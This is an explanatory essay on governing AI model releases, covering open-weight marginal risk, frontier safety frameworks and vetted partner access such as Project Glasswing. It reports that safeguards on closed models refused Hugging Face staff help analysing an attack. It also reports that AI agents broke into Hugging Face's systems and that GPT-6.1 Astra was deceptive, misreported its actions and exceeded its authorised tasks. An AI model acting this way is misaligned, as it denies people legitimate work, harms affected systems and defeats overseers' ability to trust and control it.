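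NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater for future models than for open models already in circulation. The last condition makes every published model part of the baseline. However, NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe.

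NTIA also admitted a weakness in waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so proof that a model was too dangerous to publish might arrive only after publication. To address this, NTIA proposed that the government measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, define the warning signs that should prompt action, and retain enough experts to respond, if necessary by restricting access to later models.

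The federal government still does not restrict the publication of weights. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times, officials told AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that open-weight models, including Chinese ones, would be exempt, although some in Washington had considered restricting them. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that an exempt model might still face review later if its capabilities increased sharply.

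The White House did not explain its decision. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two motives: anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, which would make a review largely ineffective, and an exemption might encourage American companies to publish more models in competition with China's. The first is a poor reason, because the programme tests cyber capability, which remains when safeguards are removed. Officials would learn at least as much from testing an open model as from testing a closed one. The second fits National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross's statement that he wants the world to prefer American open models.

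In practice the policy is close to what NTIA recommended, except that NTIA wanted the government to look for signs of danger. Federal testers do examine open models after release, as they did with DeepSeek's in 2025. But the exemption means that developers don't have to submit models for testing before release, so any evidence of danger is likely to come after the weights are public. A more basic objection, made in an article in Tech Policy Press, is that a company should have to reduce its model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not it publishes the weights, which is a separate business decision.

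### The July 2026 letter

While officials were still considering restrictions, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Microsoft organised it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The first signatories also included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir, Hugging Face (the main site for sharing open models), Mozilla and the Linux Foundation.

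The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of the weights and altered copies are hard to trace. They oppose prohibition for three main reasons.

Their economic argument is that open models increase competition. If many companies can build on and host the same models, prices fall, and customers can take their data and customised models elsewhere instead of depending on one supplier. This is probably right about the businesses that use AI, but it is less convincing about chips and computing, where Kapoor and colleagues thought open models would do little to reduce the dominance of a few firms.

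The signatories' second reason is that publishing weights lets a large community examine how a model behaves, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers have long done with open-source software. But a fix to open-source software protects the users who install it, whereas an attacker will keep the old version of a model after its developer publishes a safer one. Weights also reveal less than source code does. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some research needs the training data, which developers of open-weight models often don't release.

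The third reason is that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They can be breached, misused or break down in ways that outsiders cannot see, harming everyone who depends on them at once. An incident that same month partly supports this. Autonomous agents, which later turned out to be OpenAI's, broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Manhattan Institute, safeguards on leading closed models blocked requests from Hugging Face's staff for help analysing the attack, so they finished the work with Z.AI's open GLM-5.2 on their own servers. But open models can also become single points of failure. Developers have built more than 150,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular base model can spread to everything built on it.

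The signatories go further than the marginal-risk method. They want policymakers to avoid "premature" restrictions and tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Kapoor and colleagues would accept evidence, including from before release, that a harm is likely. If a government may act only on harm that has already happened, thousands of people will have downloaded the weights by the time it acts.

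OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign the letter at first. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that these three leaders in closed models had the most to gain from a crackdown. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that critics, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, warned of "regulatory capture", in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. But many signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents them computers.

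The opposition soon shrank. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI, and the August version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists about 270, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic never signed. It published its own position three days after the letter, saying that it had never advocated a ban on open weights but remained worried about misuse. The letter doesn't commit signatories to publishing anything, so OpenAI and Google may still choose not to publish their best models.

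### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

Leading American developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust suits so that they can cooperate against security threats such as "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed that any developer claiming this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

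The proposal responds to the popularity of Chinese open-weight models, which made up 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The Manhattan Institute blames this partly on American companies releasing open models only occasionally, so customers can't plan around them. It also considers the Chinese models less safe. US government testers found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. They also found that software agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as those built on the American models.

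These figures suggest that a new open model could reduce some risks, which is easy to miss when the discussion is about "added" risk. If a company replaces an easily hijacked model with one that is harder to hijack, its customers are safer. But this helps only with people who want a safe model, because someone planning an attack will choose whichever model is most useful and remove its safeguards.

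The Manhattan Institute accepts that its target is narrow, because a release must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and not a threat to its developer's intellectual property. The first two requirements are in tension, since a model that beats every open alternative adds risk if it is also better at something dangerous. The independent evaluation is supposed to detect that added risk. But a developer that must publish on schedule to keep its antitrust protection will badly want its model to pass, and so may politicians who want to overtake China.

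### Many small steps

The main objection to marginal risk becomes clear when developers regularly release models that each beat the last. In the invented laboratory task from the Heron example, 10% of novices succeed using only the internet. Suppose developers may publish a model's weights if the model raises the success rate by no more than 2 percentage points over the best open model already available, and each new release adds the full 2 points.

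| Open-weight release | Novices who succeed | Added since the last release | Added since internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | – | – |
| 1st | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2nd | 14% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3rd | 16% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 10th | 30% | 2 points | 20 points |

Every release passes, yet novices using the tenth model succeed three times as often as they did with the internet alone, which is as much uplift as Heron gave. Five developers each publishing two models a year could release all ten in twelve months. If they had measured every model against the internet alone and kept Heron's limit of 5 points, the third release would have failed.

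Small steps are also much harder to detect than their sum. Researchers would need about 3,800 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 60 for a rise from 10% to 30%. Developers are unlikely to run the larger study before each release. If they may publish weights unless somebody shows added risk, a series of real increases could pass because nobody could detect them.

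Several groups have warned that risk can build up across releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open-weight release with the previous one a "slippery slope" and bad policy. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the danger of "risk creep". Even Tse and colleagues, who recommend marginal analysis, concede that releases that look acceptable one at a time can add up to a substantial risk, and they ask developers to review their thresholds periodically for this reason.

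Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the safety frameworks of at least six large companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. They fear that safety standards could fall suddenly as well as gradually, since a single careless release could give every other company a reason to relax its own. They remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards by pointing to a competitor that had killed more passengers.

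Supporters of the moving baseline reply that a fixed one leaves out what attackers already have. Suppose the tenth model is public and another developer has just trained one that is exactly as capable. The new model adds 20 points over the internet alone, so it fails against the fixed baseline. But anyone can already get those 20 points by downloading the tenth model, so withholding the new one would deprive ordinary users of some benefit and stop hardly any attackers. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

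The reply has some merit, but Williams and colleagues list three assumptions it depends on: attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. They think the last is unlikely to hold, because two models can have different strengths. The reply also doesn't work for accidents. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, a second model with the same fault will harm additional people, even though the first was already available.

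More importantly, the reply justifies only matching the best open model, and all ten releases in the table went beyond that. A rule could therefore use both baselines, letting developers publish anything no more dangerous than what is already public and applying a fixed limit to any model that goes further. Among developers who followed the rule, the climb would stop after the second release.

Such a rule would still let the least careful developer set the level of risk for everyone else. If one company ignored it and published the tenth model, all the others could match it, though they would have to find out how dangerous that model was. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that a developer justified one release by comparing it with other models, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.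 Anyone who wanted to use those models as a baseline would have had to do the testing themselves.

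## The case for letting the developer's own thresholds decide

A developer can compare its new model with existing models only if somebody has tested the existing ones. Many leading developers prefer to test each model against limits they set in advance in their own frontier safety frameworks. The nonprofit METR introduced the idea of publishing such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

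Developers argue that they should make the decision because they know the model best. Their staff can test versions without safeguards, see how training went, and change the tests as models improve. Anthropic stopped relying on a fixed list of tests in 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

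A developer can also act faster than an outside regulator is likely to. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached a new and more dangerous level of hacking ability. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, after a few days of testing, and was already pausing work that did not meet stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), if the company's monitoring suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false and should otherwise pause the activity.

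Thresholds also let a developer restrict only what its tests find dangerous. A model that could help novices make biological weapons needs filters on biology, but people can still use it freely to write software. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used enough computing, which is a much cruder guide.

### Four frameworks compared

Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. The table's entries for Google DeepMind and Meta follow METR's December 2025 comparison.

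| Developer | Risk areas | Main threshold for biological weapons | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Filters, access controls, jailbreak testing and security against theft |
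| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | "High": meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables novices to create known threats | Safeguards before release and security during development |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale, compared with no generative AI | Mitigation, with conditions for halting deployment and development |
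| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | How far the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | An end to development if the risk is critical and Meta cannot mitigate it |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has a "Critical" level. In biology, a model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by carrying out the whole engineering process without a human. In cybersecurity, a model can reach it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

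The companies disagree about which risks need a threshold. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the risks that version 2.2 covered. Anthropic still restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, so the company apparently relied on its own judgement.

Three of the four companies wrote a fixed baseline into at least one threshold. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with the best models of 2023. A rival's release therefore cannot make these thresholds harder to cross. Meta's wording seems to allow this, because a model doesn't "uniquely" enable something that a rival's model already makes possible.

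At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. At OpenAI, senior staff in a Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At both companies, executives who also have to think about revenue usually make the final decision. METR also found some accountability arrangements in Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that across the industry it was often unclear who could make the final decision or veto a release.

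The thresholds in the table stay the same whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights. A model above a threshold needs filters and monitoring, which rules out open weights, as it did for Heron. But the thresholds include no extra margin for what people might do to the downloaded weights of a model just below one.

### What the revisions changed

In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

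Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to recommend ways for governments to detect and respond to such threats. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to cause a catastrophe by jailbreaking a model or stealing its weights. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations alone.

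The rewrite also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover its models' abilities and safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Later revisions let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's board, request an outside review and approve the reviewers. But outside review is automatic only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk.

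Some smaller changes reduced scrutiny or narrowed a threshold. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share fully unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since then, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

In the same month, Anthropic reworked its threshold for automated AI research, which it had already clarified in April. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. The policy defines "dramatically" as twice the rate of progress. If effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' growth into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

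The July change settled a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its old rate but AI tools double it and so keep it constant. Anthropic would not consider the second condition met here, because it wants to catch runaway acceleration, which it admits it has found difficult to define. The choice is defensible, but a developer could depend heavily on AI to do its research before meeting that condition.

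OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, since the old Critical threshold had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interests. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks on the EU Code's fixed list. OpenAI therefore returned to a subject close to the one it had dropped voluntarily, this time to meet legal requirements.

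### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 met the relevant threshold, which was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But since October 2024 its policy had required it to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and it could not do so for Opus 4.

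Anthropic therefore applied its "ASL-3" standard, a set of safeguards against misuse and theft. These include classifiers that screen requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, and continual searches for new jailbreaks. Uncertainty about the model's danger was enough reason to apply the safeguards, so Anthropic did not have to wait for proof. Supporters of open weights would require proof of danger before a model is restricted.

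Days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the standard. Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May and excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees who might steal the weights, from the threats that ASL-3 had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the main danger was a jailbreak giving large numbers of people an unguarded model, and that few employees would be capable of theft. This is plausible, but the company changed the requirement shortly before it had to meet it, and no outsider had to approve the change.

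In August 2026, OpenAI similarly could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capability. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

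In further tests, experts watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combine them into working attacks. On this evidence, OpenAI rated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. It had never given a model that rating before, and in the same announcement it judged the safeguards good enough for release. Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That left filters and monitoring to stop the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

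The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it sets no minimum refusal rate and leaves OpenAI to decide what is sufficient. The rule on halting development also left room for interpretation. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls throughout August. It arguably should have stopped everything until it specified the Critical safeguards if failing to rule out a threshold counts as crossing it, as it effectively did for Opus 4. But if a model crosses a threshold only when the developer declares that it has, the halt never applied, because OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before making its declaration.

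OpenAI was due to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not, because of how the model behaved. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Persistence is valuable in a model that works alone, but it can also lead the model to ignore a limit that blocks its task.

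The cancellation is good evidence that a company will sometimes enforce its own standards even when doing so hurts its business. It came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and the company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence, and that its new requirements slow releases.

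But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the published thresholds, which concern what a model can do. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour in highly capable models, but Jain referred to a bar that the public cannot see. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not name those evaluations. If OpenAI lowered the bar for a later model, outsiders might not know.

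### How much the frameworks commit developers to

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much the twelve published frameworks commit their companies to. They scored every framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded the quotations and reasoning behind each score so that others could check it.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, nearly triple the median.

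| Part of risk management | Median | Best existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

The gap is largest in governance, where developers can borrow practices from other industries. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Even the best practice in risk analysis was poor. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

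These scores measure written commitments, not how safe a company's models are. A developer could take great care but write little down, or promise a lot and ignore it. The scoring also involves judgement. Its criteria came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos of the nonprofit SaferAI, a co-author of the study. A company might reasonably question whether a framework for nuclear plants suits software that changes every few months. Anthropic's score also predates the company's 2026 rewrite of its commitments.

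The finding about vague language is harder to dismiss because anyone can check it against the text. Many companies write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and several promise to develop safeguards later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the company's 2025 revision doesn't state how certain it must be that its safeguards work, so the document isn't much of a commitment.

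Developers may also find vague commitments more attractive as governments turn voluntary promises into law. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor could check whether a company met a measurable pass mark much more easily than whether its safeguards were "appropriate".

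### If a rival releases first

Some frameworks allow a developer to relax its rules because of what competitors do. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for doing so. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

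These conditions keep the clause from simply letting developers copy the worst company, but they still allow safeguards to weaken gradually. Suppose one developer's safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests, a second's stop 90%, and a careless third's stop 50%. The first two could drop to 70% and 65% and still be more protective than the third. The public would know about the change but could not stop it.

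Under Anthropic's clause, by contrast, if the company thinks AI is imposing a high level of risk across the industry and relies on the argument that its own model adds relatively little, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. If this argument is a major part of the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, in addition to the usual executives. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small.

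A separate appendix sets out when Anthropic would delay for safety reasons. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and clearly leads its competitors, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race against a competitor with weak safety measures, when commercial pressure would be greatest. It says only that it would strongly consider a pause in cases the appendix does not cover.

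Critics see this as proof that developers weaken their own rules under competition. The timing of Anthropic's rewrite gives them some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that ruling out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published the new policy two weeks later. Anthropic loosened its commitment because it feared that one developer would pause while less careful ones raced ahead, but it conceded in the rewrite that this had not yet happened.

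Developers reply that an unconditional promise could make the world less safe. If a careful company stops and others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Holding back is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and reports that tighter security has made its research much slower and more expensive.

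This reply is convincing about why a company won't bind itself alone, but it weakens the case for letting each company decide. If competition can make a sensible developer abandon its limits, rules that each developer can rewrite are least reliable when the danger is highest. Anthropic largely accepts this. It concludes in its policy that the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is adequate. OpenAI has also proposed shared thresholds, partly because a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It did not specify where the threshold for its first proposed check should be or how a developer would pass that check.

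### Tests tied to a release date

Developers usually test a model shortly before releasing it. Tying every other safety duty to the same date would let outsiders know when to expect results. But a launch involves many teams and a lot of money, and an unfinished test delays it. Staff will be under pressure to finish on time even if the work is poor, and a test that fails to draw out a model's full capabilities makes the model look safer than it is.

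Anthropic has had trouble with fixed deadlines. In 2024 it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late because its teams wanted to improve their elicitation. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. OpenAI gave a related reason for changing its methods in 2025, saying it was releasing models so often that it needed tests it could run quickly, with slower and deeper studies to check them periodically.

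A deadline tied to release can also come too late, because employees may use a model for months before customers do. OpenAI now runs an alignment check that can block a model from internal use, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra.

Reporting on a regular schedule, as Anthropic now does with its Risk Reports, eases the pressure on any single launch and covers models that the company uses only internally. But between reports, a developer relies on evidence about an older model, which is reasonable if progress is gradual and the safety margin covers several months of improvement. Anthropic therefore still publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already assessed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research. Open weights cannot be recalled once released,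 so scheduled reports cannot replace testing them beforehand.

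## The case for giving vetted partners access first

A frontier safety framework sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, but usually gives little guidance on who should get the model. Some researchers and developers think the choice of recipients matters more. A bank can use a model that finds software flaws to repair its systems, and a criminal can use the same model to break in. Keeping the model secret would deny the bank this help, while releasing it to everyone would also help the criminal. On this view, the developer should first give access to people who will use the model for defence, and widen access later.

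The argument works best when defenders can use a head start. In cybersecurity they can, because attackers can no longer exploit a flaw once everyone has installed the fix. A head start is harder to use in biology. A laboratory might use early access to design a vaccine, but testing and distributing it would take far longer than releasing a software update.

### Responsible access policies

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, criticized developers for choosing who got access to their models in an ad hoc and opaque way. For example, OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for a trusted party. Kembery and Reed proposed that each developer publish a "responsible access policy". The developer would test what a model can do under each style of access, assess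 the risks posed by each group of users, and commit in advance to conditions for granting or revoking access.

They suggested a matrix of access types and user groups to make the decisions easy to follow. A developer might fill it in as follows for Heron, the imaginary model that raises novices' success at a laboratory task by 20 percentage points without its filters and by 2 points with them.

| Style of access | General public | Known virology laboratories | Government evaluators |
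|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service with filters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted service without biology filters | No | Named staff only, with logging | Yes |
| Further training on the developer's servers | No | Only after a separate test | Yes |
| Copy of the weights | No | No | Only on an isolated computer |

The risk depends on how many people have access as well as who they are. Suppose one person in 10,000 would misuse Heron. A filtered public service with a million users would reach 100 such people. If it raised each one's chance of success at the task by 2 percentage points, it would lead to about 2 extra successes. An unfiltered service for 1,000 laboratory staff would reach 0.1 such people on average, even if the vetting caught nobody. At 20 percentage points each, it would lead to 0.02 extra successes. With 100,000 staff, it would lead to 2, the same as the public service. This comparison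 understates the risk from laboratory staff, since a trained virologist could do more harm than a novice. Still, a short list can be fairly safe even with mediocre checks, though the checks have to improve as the list grows.

The policy would also include what Kembery and Reed call "roll-forward" and "roll-back" commitments. Heron's developer might promise to offer laboratories further training after six months of logs without misuse, and to suspend the unfiltered service if an outsider gained access. Kembery and Reed advise particular caution about releasing downloadable weights, which cannot be rolled back.

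Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warn that restricting access too much can delay safety research and leave decisions about advanced AI to a small group. They doubt that companies will strike the right balance by default, partly because responsible choices might conflict with duties to shareholders.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic put the idea into practice on a large scale with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. In February, Anthropic was already worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a new model widely.

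Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessors at turning software flaws into working attacks, or "exploits". Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, gave it flaws that the earlier Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines malicious code, so these were not complete attacks on Firefox. In the version of the test that Anthropic reported in the model's system card, nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still beat the older models after testers removed them.

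The model also found flaws nobody knew about. One, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic found it in a search of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other problems. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. That is probably the most worrying result, since it suggests that an attacker would not need to be an expert.

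Carlini and colleagues had not trained the model specifically to hack. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone, which also made the model better at repairing software flaws. A developer therefore can't easily sell a model that can repair these flaws but not exploit them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so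 AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

In May the Institute tested a newer version, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a second simulation, which the first version had failed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic gave this version to its partners too. The partners therefore had a more capable model than the one AISI first tested, which is a good reason to repeat the tests behind each cell of an access matrix.

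Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the public. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons. Anthropic states in the system card that its framework did not require the restriction. So the best-known case of vetted access did not follow from any published commitment about access.

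Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger. They point out that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 more widely even though, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This could equally mean that OpenAI was too relaxed. Limiting a model to one company's vetted partners protects people less if attackers can get a similar ability elsewhere with weaker checks.

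### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its access scheme Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners could use the model only for defence and would share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

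Anthropic's monitoring software flagged suspicious requests from partners but did not block them. A defender sometimes has to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, so a strict filter would have stopped much of the project's intended work. Safety therefore depended mostly on the choice of partners.

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. A Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

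Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did less well. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model estimated that it had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or about 14%. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic thought its count missed some patches. But several maintainers said they lacked the time to keep up, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

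If more organisations had the model, they would find more flaws, but maintainers also need time and staff to fix them. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much safer people are.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that an attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best cyber tools, which is too many for Anthropic to hand-pick.

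### OpenAI's Daybreak

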